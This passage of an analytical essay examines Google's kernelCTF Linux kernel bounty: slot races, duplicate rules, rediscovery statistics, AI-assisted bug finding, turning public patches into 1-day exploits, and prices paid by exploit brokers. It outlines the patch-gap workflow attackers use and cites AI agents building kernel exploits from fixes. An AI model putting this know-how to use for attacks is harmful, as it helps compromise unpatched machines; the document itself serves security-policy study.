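*P* = *w* / (1 − (1 − *w*)(1 − *q*)).

The table compares a fast exploit that wins 80% of its races with a slow one that wins 10%. All the inputs are illustrative because nobody has measured either probability for kernelCTF.

| Chance of losing the bug between slots (*q*) | Fast exploit enters (*w* = 0.8) | Slow exploit enters (*w* = 0.1) | Fast exploit's advantage |
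|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | 69% | 1.4 times |
| 20% | 95% | 36% | 2.7 times |
| 50% | 89% | 18% | 4.9 times |
| 100% (no second chance) | 80% | 10% | 8 times |

When *q* is 20%, re-entry reduces the fast exploit's advantage from a factor of 8 to 2.7, but a slow exploit still has only about a one-in-three chance of ever winning. Re-entry nearly removes the bias only when bugs rarely disappear between slots.

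The model assumes that both probabilities stay the same from slot to slot, that results are independent, and that the author never gives up. The last assumption favors slow exploits the most, because an author who has lost four times may well publish the work without payment, as Anand did after one loss, or turn to another bug. But authors can also make their exploits faster between slots, which would raise *w*.

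The value of *q* also depends on the kind of bug. A 1-day exploit for the LTS target works only because an existing fix hasn't reached Google's current build, and the next build may well include it. A 0-day bug has no fix yet. Suppose both kinds of exploit win half their races, but the 1-day bug has an 80% chance of disappearing between slots and the 0-day bug 10%. The 1-day exploit then has a 56% chance of eventually winning, and the 0-day exploit 91%. The slot rule would then favour 0-days even without Google's bonus for them.

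Google bars the winner's bug from further LTS rewards even after updating the kernel, so a loser can enter again on that target only if their bug is different from the winner's.

Entrants also can't all have a high *w* at the same time, because their chances of winning a given race add up to at most 100%. Nebusec wrote in April 2026 that its automated system had found more than 300 kernel bugs in a few months. If one in ten of them could capture an LTS flag, the company would have 30 exploits, which is more than the number of LTS slots in a year. Nobody outside the company knows the real share, and one in ten may be far too high. ITPro's *This pause is due to a significant rise in automated submissions* (2026) reports that Google's pause of its open-source bounty will last until at least the first quarter of 2027. The pause may also be sending people to kernelCTF. Because more entrants would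 not create more slots, a backlog would lower everyone's chance of winning, especially for those with slow exploits.

### Keeping a bug for the next slot

An exploit that captures a flag 3.6 seconds after a slot opens must have been ready beforehand. Its developers may have waited an hour or several weeks, but the contest requires some waiting.

Google's rules give researchers a reason to keep an unpatched bug quiet during that time. They must report the bug to the kernel's security team within seven days of submitting the first form, regardless of when they found it. If they report it earlier and a fix reaches the main kernel before they win a slot, they lose the $20,000 bonus for a 0-day, and perhaps the chance to win on LTS at all. Entering another contest in the meantime is also risky, because Google doesn't accept a bug as a 0-day if the finder has reported its details elsewhere, and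 it gives Pwn2Own as an example.

The re-entry model also gives a rough estimate of the delay, assuming two to four weeks per slot. With *q* at 20%, the fast exploit needs an average of 0.2 further attempts after the first, or less than a week of waiting. The slow exploit needs an average of 2.6, or about five to ten weeks. The bugs that stay secret longest would therefore tend to be those with slow exploits, which an attacker with plenty of time could still use.

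In the programme's defence, a few weeks are short compared with the life of a typical kernel bug. The packet-socket bug was 20 years old when its finder reported it, and Lee's was two or three. Four more weeks add about 4% to two years of exposure, and without the prospect of a reward the finder might never have looked. That is a fair argument for a bounty, but the risk may not be the same every week. If AI tools lead several people to the same bug at about the same time, as the kernel's security team has observed, the weeks after one person finds it may be the most dangerous. Lee wasn't surprised that somebody else had found his bug, since an AI system had found it for him without much guidance.

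Waiting is also easier for teams that hold several bugs. If each bug has a 20% chance of being lost between slots, a researcher with one bug has an 80% chance of still having something to enter next time, while a team with three unrelated bugs has a 99% chance. The team can enter its fastest exploit first and keep the others in reserve. Over a few years, such teams would win a larger share of the slots than their share of the bugs found, and the corpus would increasingly reflect the parts of the kernel they search and the tools they use.

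## Duplicate rules and independent discovery of the same bug

A researcher who loses the race for a slot can submit the same exploit again when Google releases the next kernel. If another researcher claims the bug first, however, the loss is usually final, because Google pays for each vulnerability only once per target.

One bug can earn rewards on all three targets, and different people can collect them. If one researcher exploits a bug only on LTS, someone else can still exploit it on COS or the mitigation target.

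To apply this rule, Google decides whether two bugs are the same by looking at the patch. If one patch fixes several bugs, Google assumes they share a root cause and treats any further exploit for them on that target as a duplicate. If maintainers fix one bug in several patches, perhaps once in the main kernel and again in an older release line, Google still counts it as one bug.

Without the provision for several patches, a researcher could claim twice for the same mistake. The assumption about a shared root cause is more doubtful. Google's example is a patch that brings a newer version of a whole component into an older kernel. *Re* (Koczka, 2023), a mailing-list reply that quotes Google's announcement of kernelCTF, mentions a real case in which the io_uring developers replaced the component in kernel 5.10 with the version from 5.15. A patch like that might remove ten unrelated bugs, but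 Google would pay for only one of them on each target, so the corpus may understate how many exploitable bugs the component had.

The novel-technique award is exempt from the duplicate rule because Google is paying for the method, so an old bug still qualifies. Under the 2022 rules a duplicate earned $0, but Vela promised at least $20,000 for one that demonstrated a new technique. Some bugs can therefore have two exploits in the corpus. Whoever wrote the later exploit may well have learned about the bug from the earlier one, so the pair doesn't prove that two people found the bug independently.

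Google has good reason not to pay for ordinary duplicates. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017), a study of how often several people report the same bug, warns that bounty hunters sometimes invent aliases to submit one bug repeatedly. In 2022 Google also tried to prevent duplicates by encouraging participants to link to Syzkaller's public reports, so that others could see which bugs had already been exploited. This saves researchers wasted work, but someone who independently finds one of those bugs may see that it has been exploited and never submit anything.

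### Seven days of protection

Google doesn't want the details of a bug before a patch exists. Once the patch is public, anyone can read it, work out what was wrong and submit a 1-day exploit. The finder of the original 0-day could therefore lose the reward to someone who learned about the bug as a result of the finder's own report.

To prevent this, Google splits the submission into stages:

1. The finder captures a flag and sends it to Google with the exploit's checksum, without describing the bug.
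2. Within seven days, the finder reports the bug to the kernel's security team.
3. The finder waits for the patch to reach a release candidate of the main kernel or a stable release line.
4. Within another seven days, the finder returns to the form and adds the details.

If a rival submits a 1-day exploit for the same bug during those final seven days, the finder keeps priority.

The protection depends on getting credit for the bug. The patch should name the finder in its "Reported-By" line, where kernel developers record who told them about a problem. Without that line, Google accepts a 0-day submission only if it was the first for that patch, going by the date of the first form. If it is unclear who reported the bug, Google can split, reduce or cancel the bonus, or withdraw the protection.

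Reported-By lines are one of the few public records that might show independent discovery. Two names could mean that two people found the bug separately or that they worked together. Somebody who reports the bug after the maintainers have finished the patch may not be named.

### Two collisions

In April 2024, Alexander Popov, a researcher at PT SWARM, was using a customised version of Syzkaller to test the kernel's virtual sockets, which carry data between a virtual machine and its host. It produced a crash caused by the bug now known as CVE-2024-50264. The bug had been in the kernel since August 2016, and an ordinary user could trigger it without a user namespace. Popov put it aside because he expected exploiting it to be painful, and then lost it to Hyunwoo Kim and Wongi Lee, who used it at kernelCTF.

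After the collision, Popov considered giving up but carried on, because he thought Kim and Lee's six-stage exploit was very complicated and he had other ideas for exploiting the bug. With Syzkaller, he had found by chance a cleaner way to trigger it without killing the exploit's own process. He chose Ubuntu Server 24.04 as his target and devised what he describes as a novel technique for corrupting the kernel's message objects.

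At least two parties had found the bug by autumn 2024, about eight years after it entered the kernel. Defenders would want to know this, and also that there was a second way to exploit the bug on a widely used distribution. Both facts are public because Popov wrote about his disappointment. Nobody knows how many less patient researchers in his position have published nothing.

Lee Jia Jie's collision over CVE-2026-53264 was much closer. Kyle Zeng reported the bug two days before TyphoonPwn 2026, and Lee didn't learn of this until a few days after the contest. Lee wrote in his STAR Labs article that he used AI to find the bug, write a program that triggered it, and speed up the exploit. He doesn't say how Zeng found it, so we can't conclude from this case that AI tools led both of them to the bug.

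Lee could have had trouble at kernelCTF too, even with a flag. If the patch had credited only Zeng, Google could have refused Lee the 0-day bonus and the seven days of protection, leaving Lee to compete with everyone who could read the patch.

Lee also searched the kernel for the same kind of mistake and found another exploitable bug in the performance-monitoring code. Anyone who read the patch for the first bug could try the same search. If two people did so separately and found the same second bug, their discoveries wouldn't be fully independent.

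### Estimating how many bugs remain

Overlap between finders can also help estimate how many bugs nobody has found. Biologists use a method called capture-recapture to count fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then catch more. If a third of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about a third of all the fish.

Suppose that one group of researchers finds 20 bugs in a kernel component and another group, working independently, finds 15, of which 5 are also on the first group's list. A third of the second group's bugs were already known to the first group, which suggests that the first group found about a third of all the bugs. The estimated total is therefore 60. In general, if the groups find *n*₁ and *n*₂ bugs with *m* in common, the estimate is

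*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m* = 20 × 15 / 5 = 60.

The two groups have found 30 different bugs out of an estimated 60, so about 30 remain. A collection that drops duplicates would contain the same 30 bugs, but readers couldn't use it to estimate how many remain. Because the numbers are small, one shared bug more or less also changes the estimate considerably. If the groups had shared four bugs instead of five, the estimated total would have been 75, and with six it would have been 50. Google's policy of merging bugs that share a patch could easily cause an error of that size, because two groups that found different bugs fixed by the same patch would appear to have found the same bug.

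The formula assumes that all the bugs are equally easy to find, which is certainly false. Imagine a component with 20 easy bugs, which each group has a 50% chance of finding, and 200 hard ones, which each group has a 5% chance of finding. On average, each group finds 10 easy bugs and 10 hard ones, and the two groups have 5 easy bugs and 0.5 hard ones in common. The formula gives 20 × 20 / 5.5, or about 73 bugs, although the component has 220. Both groups tend to find the same easy bugs, which makes it look as though fewer bugs remain than actually do.

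Real bug reports show signs of this problem. Among bugs with one duplicate report in Herr and colleagues' data, about 20% for Chrome and around 30% for Android had at least one more. Given how often any duplicate occurred, the expected figures would be about 6% and 12% if every bug were equally easy to find and reports arrived at random. The most likely explanation, which Herr and colleagues also suggest, is that some bugs are easier to find than others. But bugs that take longer to fix would also collect more reports, and people who use aliases would inflate the count.

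The estimate can also be too high. If one group studies only network code and the other only file systems, they will find almost none of the same bugs, and the kernel will seem to contain far more bugs than it does. KernelCTF participants read each other's write-ups and then search the same components, so an estimate based on their findings is probably too low.

### Published rediscovery rates

Studies of rediscovery usually report a simpler figure, the share of bugs that somebody else also finds. An early example, Ozment's *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005), counted the Microsoft security bulletins from 2002 to 2004 that credited more than one finder. Herr and colleagues give Ozment's result as just under 8% in one place and 6.84% in another.

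Herr and colleagues collected 2,679 records of serious bugs in Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. They counted a bug as rediscovered if a different party reported it after the first report and before the fix became public. Their first version, published in July 2017, mistakenly included duplicates that Google's automated testing system had generated by itself. Checking the records by hand lowered the rediscovery rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points each. They also withdrew the original abstract's claim that rediscovery of bugs held by the US National Security Agency (NSA) might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year.

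For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, used much rarer data from a private group they call BUSBY, which let them study 207 of its exploits from 2002 to 2016. They checked how many of the underlying bugs outsiders had found and made public.

| Study | Bugs examined | Rediscovered |
|---|---|---|
| Ozment | Microsoft bulletins, 2002–2004 | 7–8% |
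| Herr and colleagues | 1,798 in Chrome | 10.8% |
| Herr and colleagues | 472 in Firefox | 14.0% |
| Herr and colleagues | 352 in Android | 21.9% |
| Herr and colleagues | 57 in OpenSSL | 3.5% |
| Ablon and Bogart | 207 private exploits | 5.76% in a year, about 40% over 14 years |

The OpenSSL figure is probably too low. In 2014, a Google researcher and a Finnish company independently found Heartbleed, a severe bug that had been in OpenSSL for years, within days of each other. OpenSSL's records credit only the Google researcher, so the data doesn't count Heartbleed as a bug that was found twice.

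Herr and colleagues dispute RAND's results, especially the finding that outsiders disclose only 0.87% of the exploits' bugs within 90 days. Their own three-month rates were 9.5% for Chrome and 20.2% for Android. They argue that RAND's sample was small and mostly concerned closed-source software, and that nobody else can check it because the data are secret. Ablon and Bogart consider the exploits in their RAND sample fairly representative of a capable government's arsenal.

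Part of the disagreement comes from what each team measured. Herr and colleagues studied whether anyone else would report an already reported bug before it was fixed. Ablon and Bogart studied whether bugs that a private group was keeping secret would become publicly known. The group wanted exploits it could use, and may have preferred bugs that other people were unlikely to find.

But RAND's low annual figure is also partly due to how Ablon and Bogart calculated it. Using a model with a constant risk of discovery, they estimate that an exploit lasts 6.9 years on average before someone discloses its bug. That implies that outsiders disclose about 13.5% of the surviving exploits' bugs each year, which is more than twice the 5.76% in the table and within the range that Herr and colleagues found for Chrome, Firefox and Android. The 5.76% is a median across years, so a few years with many disclosures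 hardly affect it. The lifespan estimate leaves out 80 of the exploits, including some whose status was uncertain and some that unrelated code changes had made useless, which may raise the implied rate. Over 90 days the same model gives 3.5%, still well below the Chrome and Android figures, so the studies disagree over the short term even with this method.

Both studies also miss discoveries by people who keep them secret. Jason Healey of Columbia University told The Intercept (2017) that RAND had counted only bugs that became public, whereas critics of government stockpiles worry about other governments and criminals secretly holding the same bugs. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* makes the same objection. There is very little direct evidence on this. Herr and colleagues mention that, of five serious bugs from NSA hacking tools leaked by a group called the Shadow Brokers, someone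 else had already used one in attacks. That is 20%, but of only five bugs, which may not be typical of what the agency held.

None of the studies gives a rate for the Linux kernel as a whole, but their results allow a rough estimate of the risk of waiting for the next kernelCTF slot. Over about a month, the chance that somebody else discloses the bug is around 1% on RAND's lifespan model, 7% on the Chrome data and 14% on the Android data. In the re-entry model for slots, a slow exploit that wins 10% of its races would eventually win about 91% of the time at the 1% disclosure rate and 44% at the 14% rate. These figures leave out the chance that maintainers fix the bug for other reasons, so the real chances of winning are lower.

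### AI-assisted searching in 2026

All of these data end in 2017 or earlier, and the people who handle kernel bug reports describe a very different situation now. Linus Torvalds, who leads kernel development, complained when announcing a test version of Linux 7.1 in May 2026 that AI reports had made the security list "almost entirely unmanageable". GamingOnLinux's *Linux head says AI tools are great but they're making the security* (2026) reports that he blamed enormous duplication, with different people finding the same things. The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* page now tells researchers to treat any bug they find with AI help as already public, because the security team has repeatedly seen different people find the same bug at about the same time.

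iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure* covers a Linux root bug that became public early after a reported parallel discovery. In the article, the developer Greg Dahlman argues that AI models are unlikely to be leaking bugs from one user to another, because developers keep a reported bug secret for 14 days at most, far less time than companies take to train a new model. He thinks AI has made bugs much easier to find without making them equally easy to fix. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable kernel releases, agreed.

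Easier searching would raise rediscovery rates even if everyone used different tools. In the example of a component with 60 equally findable bugs, the groups found 20 and 15, and a third of the second group's bugs were duplicates. If AI helped each group find 40, they would share about 27, and two-thirds of each group's bugs would be duplicates. If the groups also used the same model with similar instructions, they would share even more.

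The size of the rise is unknown because none of these accounts includes a count. Torvalds and the security team see the reports as they arrive, so they are well placed to notice a change, but the duplicates could come from a few very easy bugs that hundreds of people report. Those reports would make the list unbearable but reveal little about the harder bugs that people use to win at kernelCTF. Professional impressions can also be wrong. Exploit developers told Ablon and Bogart that most of their exploits stopped working because of ordinary code changes and that rediscovery was less common. But in BUSBY's data, outsiders had found and disclosed 75 of the bugs, while code changes had removed 21.

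The kernel's advice can also conflict with Google's rules. A researcher who finds a bug with AI and treats it as public will describe it openly, without sharing the program that triggers it. That could forfeit Google's $20,000 0-day bonus, so anyone who wants the bonus has a reason to ignore the advice and hope that nobody else finds the bug that week.

Better data on how often people independently find the same bug wouldn't be hard to get. The security team could record how many people report each bug and how many days apart the reports arrive. Google could publish the same data for kernelCTF, including submissions that earned nothing. Nebusec, with its 300 bugs, and OpenAI, with its 948 exploits, could compare lists and publish only the size of the overlap, without revealing anything about unpatched bugs.

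If both companies' systems tend to find the same easy bugs, an estimate of the kernel's total number of bugs based on that overlap would be too low. But the overlap's dependence on the tools makes it useful for judging how dangerous a particular bug is. An attacker can run much the same tools, and could probably find a bug that both systems found.

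## Exploits for bugs that are already patched

An attacker doesn't have to find a kernel bug to use it, because a public fix reveals what was wrong and machines without the fix remain vulnerable. KernelCTF pays for exploits built this way. Google wrote in October 2023 that its kernel bounties were the first to let researchers earn money from n-day exploits for bugs they hadn't found. *One shot, Triple kill* also says this sets kernelCTF apart from other bounties.

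### The test for a 0-day

Google treats a bug as a 0-day if it meets two conditions at the time of submission. There must be no patch in the mainline tree, which is the main line of kernel development, and nobody may have disclosed the bug in any form. A public report from the automated tool Syzkaller counts as disclosure, even if nobody has looked into it. Every other bug is a 1-day, so the label covers bugs in very different states:

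- Maintainers have fixed the bug in mainline, but the target's build doesn't have the fix yet.
- Maintainers fixed the bug long ago, and it survives only on the mitigation target, which Google rarely updates.
- A report about the bug is public, but no fix exists anywhere. Google's rules call this a 1-day without a patch, although for a defender it is nearly as bad as a 0-day.

An exploit can also lose its 0-day status if a patch appears before its author submits it. The three-target exploit for CVE-2025-38001 probably earned $82,837, including the $20,000 0-day bonus. As a 1-day, it would have earned $62,837, about a quarter less. The bonus applies only to the LTS target, so on the other two a researcher earns the same for a new bug that took months to find as for one that was patched last week.

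### From a public fix to a flag

A fix usually goes from mainline to the stable and long-term release lines, and then to distributions such as Ubuntu, which maintain their own kernels. The patch gap is the time between the fix becoming public and its reaching the machines people use. Researchers who work in this gap generally do the following:

1. They follow new fixes in a few components that have produced exploitable bugs before.
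2. They pick a fix for a bug that an ordinary user could probably trigger and exploit.
3. They check that the target's current build, and preferably the next one, lacks the fix.
4. They write a program that triggers the bug and then develop it into an exploit.
5. They try to submit it before Google updates the target or a rival takes the slot.

In *OtterRoot*, Pinto describes doing this in March 2024. He wanted to enter kernelCTF and to find out whether someone could always have a working root exploit by moving from one newly fixed bug to the next. He chose CVE-2024-26809, an nftables bug that a researcher known as lonial con had found.

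| Date in 2024 | Days after the patch | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 21 March | 0 | The patch becomes public |
| 23 March | 2 | Pinto notices it |
| 24 March | 3 | Pinto has an exploit for the LTS target |
| 26 March | 5 | Pinto has a second exploit that works on several distributions |
| 23 May | 63 | The patch reaches Ubuntu and Debian |

Pinto was fast partly because he based much of the first exploit on a technique that lonial con had shared in an earlier kernelCTF entry. The first exploit relied on addresses from a single kernel build, which was enough to capture a flag. He spent two more days on the second, which works on different kernels without changes. A researcher who only wants the bounty can stop after the first exploit, though an attacker whose victims run many different kernels would want the second.

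h0mbre started with much better instructions and still lost. The message attached to a net/sched fix stated that Lion Ackermann had found a way to use the bug for privilege escalation, and it included a script for triggering it. Because the COS slot was still open and the next release would lack the fix too, h0mbre saw no need to hurry and worked on the exploit for a few hours at a time in the evenings.

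The script didn't produce the result h0mbre expected, and h0mbre spent about two days on a wrong theory about which piece of memory the kernel had freed too early. Someone else claimed the slot a few hours before h0mbre finished. h0mbre also realised too late that the LTS target had been vulnerable. The attempt may have been hopeless anyway, because somebody had already entered the bug as a 0-day in December. If that entry covered COS, the duplicate rule would have ruled out a COS reward.

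Someone who finds a 0-day can start on an exploit before anyone else knows about the bug, but everyone who learns of a bug from its fix can start on the same day. This puts people who can only work in the evenings at a disadvantage. Anyone writing an exploit for a patched bug (a 1-day) also needs either an open slot or a next build that still lacks the fix. When teams claim the LTS slot within seconds, as in May 2025, the next build is the only option left. Stronger competition should therefore reduce the share of 1-days on LTS, unless people learn to build 1-day exploits much faster.

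### How long the gap lasts

Pinto's 63-day figure covers one bug on two distributions. In *Aftershock*, Shehada and Qian (2026) measured the gap for Android by tracing fixes from the main kernel to Google's Android kernel branches and then to Pixel phones. Across 201 bug-branch pairs, the median delay before a fix reached a branch was 21.5 days. That figure omits cases where the branch still had no fix. Including them raises the median to at least 71.4 days.

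Fixes took a median of 181 days to reach Pixel 9 and Pixel 10 phones, although this figure comes from only eight pairs of a bug and a phone. On the day Google released them, 64.1% of the Pixel system images in the study contained at least one bug that Shehada and Qian had exploited and that was already on the public CVE list of known vulnerabilities. Android's security bulletins were little help to defenders, since they mentioned only 3 of the 17 exploited bugs during the study.

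An attacker targeting a Pixel phone may have about six months to turn a fix into an exploit. A kernelCTF participant aiming for an LTS slot usually has a few weeks, because Google replaces the build so often. A bug that takes three months to exploit would be useless to the participant but could still give the attacker three months of access. The 1-days in the corpus are therefore likely to be bugs that somebody could exploit quickly.

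### What the patch supplies

Experiments with AI systems give an idea of how much work a patch saves exploit writers. For *Patch-to-PoC*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) collected the 116 kernelCTF cases released before 24 November 2025 and tested an AI agent on the 100 that had a fix in the main kernel and would run in their setup. They gave the agent each fix, the source code and a virtual machine with the vulnerable kernel, and asked it to trigger the bug. The stronger of two models triggered the bug in 56 cases in a single run. Its attempts took 19 minutes and cost $4 on average.

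The model could have learned about some of the bugs from write-ups in its training data. But it succeeded almost as often with bugs patched after its training data ended (52%) as with earlier ones (59%), and the gap could easily be chance.

After triggering a bug, an attacker still has much to do to gain root. Shehada and Qian's agents attempted both on Android, starting with 10,301 kernel vulnerabilities made public between January 2024 and September 2026. Automated checks reduced the list to 152. The agents triggered 38 of these and built working exploits for 17, in a median of 14.3 hours. Of the $6,488 spent on those 17, triggering the bugs cost $154, or about 2%, and nearly all the money went on turning the triggers into exploits. A person might divide the effort differently, as h0mbre's two lost days suggest, but a 1-day entry is still mainly evidence of skill in building exploits, and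 gives little evidence of whether its author could have found the bug.

People had already published exploits for ten of the 38 bugs, at kernelCTF or elsewhere. The agents exploited seven of those ten, but only ten of the other 28. People may have chosen the easier bugs, in which case a test based on the corpus would make an AI system look better than it is. But there are so few bugs that the difference could be due to chance. The model may also have seen some of the published exploits in training.

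Of the 100 cases that Pu and colleagues tested, 34 involve bugs in netfilter, 50 in the rest of the network code, and only 16 elsewhere. This pattern would result if researchers watched for fixes in components that have paid before. But user namespaces also expose a lot of network code, and the 100 cases include 0-days, so patch-watching can't fully explain why so many of the bugs are in network code.

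It is less clear that researchers prefer well-described fixes. Only eight of the 100 fixes came with steps for triggering the bug, as h0mbre's did. Another 79 acknowledged a problem without giving steps, and 13 gave no sign that a bug could be triggered. Showing a preference would require the same figures for the 1-days alone and for kernel fixes in general. A researcher who recognises a serious bug in a fix described as code cleanup has done part of the discovery, even though Google would label the entry a 1-day.

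Participants may soon no longer need to watch only a few components. Shehada and Qian counted 2,439 new kernel vulnerabilities in 2025 and 5,031 in the first nine months of 2026, far too many for one person to study, but their automated checks sorted through the whole 33-month list for $1,164. If participants use similar tools, their 1-day entries could come from more parts of the kernel.

### How reliable are the labels?

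Anyone can count 0-day and 1-day entries by year and target in Google's public spreadsheet. Write-ups can't replace that count, because people choose which exploits to write about, but they do show that a 0-day and a 1-day have each beaten all three targets. Google's rules suggest that the 0-day share should be highest on LTS, which has the bonus and the newest kernels, and lowest on the mitigation target, where old bugs last longest.

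The labels should be fairly reliable about timing. The kernel's public history records when a patch appeared, and the checksum shows that an exploit for an unpatched bug existed when its author submitted the flag. They are much less reliable about who discovered what:

- A researcher can find a bug alone and still submit a 1-day, if someone else's patch appears first. This could have happened to Lee Jia Jie with the bug that Kyle Zeng also reported.
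- A 0-day can owe a lot to a known bug. If someone searches for the same mistake elsewhere in the kernel, as Lee did, and captures a flag with a new bug that turns up, the entry can still count as a 0-day.
- The same bug can have both labels. The one h0mbre worked on was a 0-day entry in December and would have been a 1-day entry later. A count of entries would include it twice, while a count of bugs would have to choose a label.

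AI blurs the distinction further. In the STAR Labs article, Lee wrote that AI was so effective at finding bugs that work on new ones felt more like n-day analysis. Shehada and Qian's exploits cost $1,692 each, including failed attempts and sorting, even though the agents started with a fix. OpenAI's automated search of the kernel cost about $1,279 per exploit. The comparison is rough because OpenAI used a different model and attacked desktop Linux, while Shehada and Qian's exploits had to escape Android's restrictions on apps. A patch surely still helps, but finding the bug may no longer be the most expensive part of developing an exploit.

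### Why kvmCTF accepts only 0-days

By contrast, Google dropped 1-days from kvmCTF, its bounty for attacks on virtual-machine software, before launching it in June 2024. The original plan covered both 0-days and 1-days, according to Vumetric's *Exploit writers invited to probe Chrome’s V8 engine, Google Cloud’s KVM* (2023). Google also increased the planned rewards, from $34,999 to $100,000 for an exploit that could write anywhere in the host's memory.

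Google's *Virtual Escape; Real Reward* (2024) describes kvmCTF as a way to find and fix vulnerabilities. An exploit for an already patched bug contributes little to that goal. KernelCTF is meant for studying exploitation, and an old bug can be as useful for that as a new one.

Unlike kernelCTF, kvmCTF also pays for incomplete attacks. A full escape from the virtual machine earns $250,000, crashing the host earns $20,000, and a limited memory read earns $10,000. Compared with kernelCTF entries, a collection of kvmCTF entries would therefore be better evidence of people's ability to find bugs but weaker evidence of their ability to finish an exploit.

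If kernelCTF adopted the same rule, its collection would be a better record of bug discovery, but it would lose entries like Pinto's. Those entries show how quickly someone can write an exploit once a fix is public, which helps people decide how soon to install updates.

### Which attackers rely on patched bugs?

Removing 1-days could also make the corpus less representative of real attacks, many of which use old bugs on machines that nobody has updated. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) compares the dates of patches and recorded exploitation for 455 vulnerabilities. The patch came first for 307 (67%), exploitation came first for 59, and the order is unknown for the other 89. The exploitation date is usually the day a catalogue listed the vulnerability, and attacks may have begun long before that, so the 67% probably overstates how often attacks began after the patch.

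Even so, an ordinary criminal who can't find new kernel bugs has to use known ones, so the 1-days are probably the part of the corpus closest to what that person would use. But kernelCTF participants hurry to exploit a bug within days or weeks of its fix, while a criminal can download their published code a year later and look for machines that are still vulnerable.

The most capable attackers have more reason to want 0-days, which work even on fully updated machines, so the 1-days probably represent these attackers less well. But Pinto's experiment weakens this argument. His second exploit worked on popular distributions for 58 days. If each exploit lasted that long, a team would need only six or seven suitable bugs a year, spread evenly, to always have one that worked.

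The 100 kernelCTF bugs that Pu and colleagues tested all have public fixes. They come from about 29 months of the programme, or roughly 40 a year. If one in six stayed exploitable on major distributions for as long as Pinto's did, kernelCTF alone would supply enough bugs. A capable team could use recent 1-days against organisations that update slowly and save its 0-days for those that update promptly.

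## Selling to brokers instead of claiming a bounty

Someone who finds an unpatched kernel bug can enter it at kernelCTF, take it to a contest, sell it to a company that reports bugs, sell it to a broker that keeps them secret, work for an employer that uses them, or tell nobody. An exploit that loses the race for a kernelCTF slot may still become public, as Anand's did, but one sold to a broker may leave no public trace for years, which makes sales to brokers the hardest of the six filters to study.

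### What each option pays, and when

Google pays a kernelCTF reward only after the researcher has published the exploit, and at least 30 days after the bug became public. A researcher who finds an unpatched bug must also wait for the maintainers to fix it, so the money usually takes well over a month to arrive. Researchers can instead have Google donate twice the reward to charity, so a $92,337 reward for a reliable 0-day exploit on LTS and COS would become a $184,674 donation.

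Contests pay comparable amounts. The security company TrendAI owns the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), which runs the Pwn2Own contests. TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege* lists prizes of $30,000 to $90,000 for privilege escalation through the Windows kernel at Pwn2Own's 2024 Vancouver event. Contests can also accept bugs that kernelCTF cannot. The winner of TyphoonPwn's Linux category in 2025 used a bug that Ubuntu's developers had introduced by adopting only half of a two-part change. The bug could not earn a bounty from kernelCTF, which has no Ubuntu target. SSD Secure Disclosure, which runs TyphoonPwn, published the exploit after Ubuntu released its fix. SSD also buys research outside the contest and lets sellers stay anonymous. In its notice about the Ubuntu bug, SSD promises high payouts but gives no amounts.

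The Zero Day Initiative (ZDI) also buys bugs outside its contests. According to its *How It Works*, ZDI staff check the submission, make an offer, pay promptly if the researcher accepts, and then tell the affected vendor. ZDI requires exclusivity and must know who the seller is, but it will keep the name from the vendor and the public. The bug still gets fixed, but the seller doesn't have to wait for the fix to be paid.

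A broker acts as quickly as a bounty programme, but the bug stays unpatched. Zerodium, a US broker, promised to review each submission within a week and to send the first payment within a week, sometimes paying the rest in instalments. Netragard (2010), another US broker, paid in three equal instalments over three months and took all rights to the exploit and any information about it. A researcher who accepts such terms can't publish the work or take credit for it. The kernel's maintainers learn of the bug only if somebody else finds it or catches an attacker using it.

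Buyers pay in instalments to protect themselves against a patch. Tsyrklevich (2015), in *Hacking Team*, describes an example from the leaked emails of an Italian company that sold surveillance software to governments. Vitaliy Toropov, a Russian freelancer, sold the company exploits for Flash, then a common browser add-on. He received about half the price at once and a quarter in each of the next two months, provided nobody had patched the bug. When a patch appeared within a month of his third sale, he supplied a replacement for free, in effect selling two bugs for $39,000.

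Some researchers find bugs for a salary, so they never negotiate over single bugs. *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia* (Uren, 2025) traces how two firms that employed such researchers, Azimuth Security and Linchpin Labs, became Trenchant, a division of the US defence contractor L3Harris. On a smaller scale, Hacking Team's emails show that in 2014 the company hired Eugene Ching, a researcher in Singapore, as a consultant for about $60,000 a year. It later paid him a bonus of about $20,000 for a Windows privilege escalation exploit. His contract barred him from competing for three years.

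A researcher who keeps a bug earns nothing from it and takes on no obligations, but the bug can lose its value at any time. The researcher may be waiting for a better offer or may have put the bug aside, as Alexander Popov did with the virtual-socket bug he later lost to a kernelCTF entry.

### Advertised prices and documented sales

Most publicly known prices come from brokers' advertisements. CyberScoop's *$45,000 bounty offered for Linux zero days* reported that in early 2018 Zerodium temporarily raised its price for Linux privilege escalation by $15,000, to $45,000. According to Osborne's *Zerodium offers $45,000 for Linux zero-day vulnerabilities*, the exploit had to work on default installations of popular distributions such as Ubuntu, Debian and Fedora, which is harder than exploiting one kernel build to capture a flag. Security Affairs gave Zerodium's usual range as $10,000 to $30,000,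 which is consistent with that increase, but also mentioned up to $100,000 for local privilege escalation, which is hard to reconcile with a promotion at $45,000.

Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates, was offering $100,000 for privilege escalation on either Linux or Windows when TrendAI consulted its list in April 2026. The Russian broker Operation Zero advertises $150,000 for Windows, according to Halcyon's *Russian Operation Zero (OpZero) Specializes in Acquiring Zero-Day Exploits*. In September 2023, it announced a single price range for Android that covered everything from privilege escalation to complete attacks, Security Affairs reported.

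Sellers also advertise. Positive Technologies' *Sale of a Linux 0-day Vulnerability* (2026) records a dark-web listing from May 2026, and the company's *Sale of a 0day exploit LPE for Android* (2026) records another from June.

| Date | Who named the price | Item | Price | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2018 | Zerodium | Linux privilege escalation | Up to $45,000 | Buyer's offer |
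| September 2023 | Operation Zero | Android, from privilege escalation to a full chain | $200,000 to $20 million | Buyer's offer |
| April 2026 | Crowdfense | Linux privilege escalation | $100,000 | Buyer's offer |
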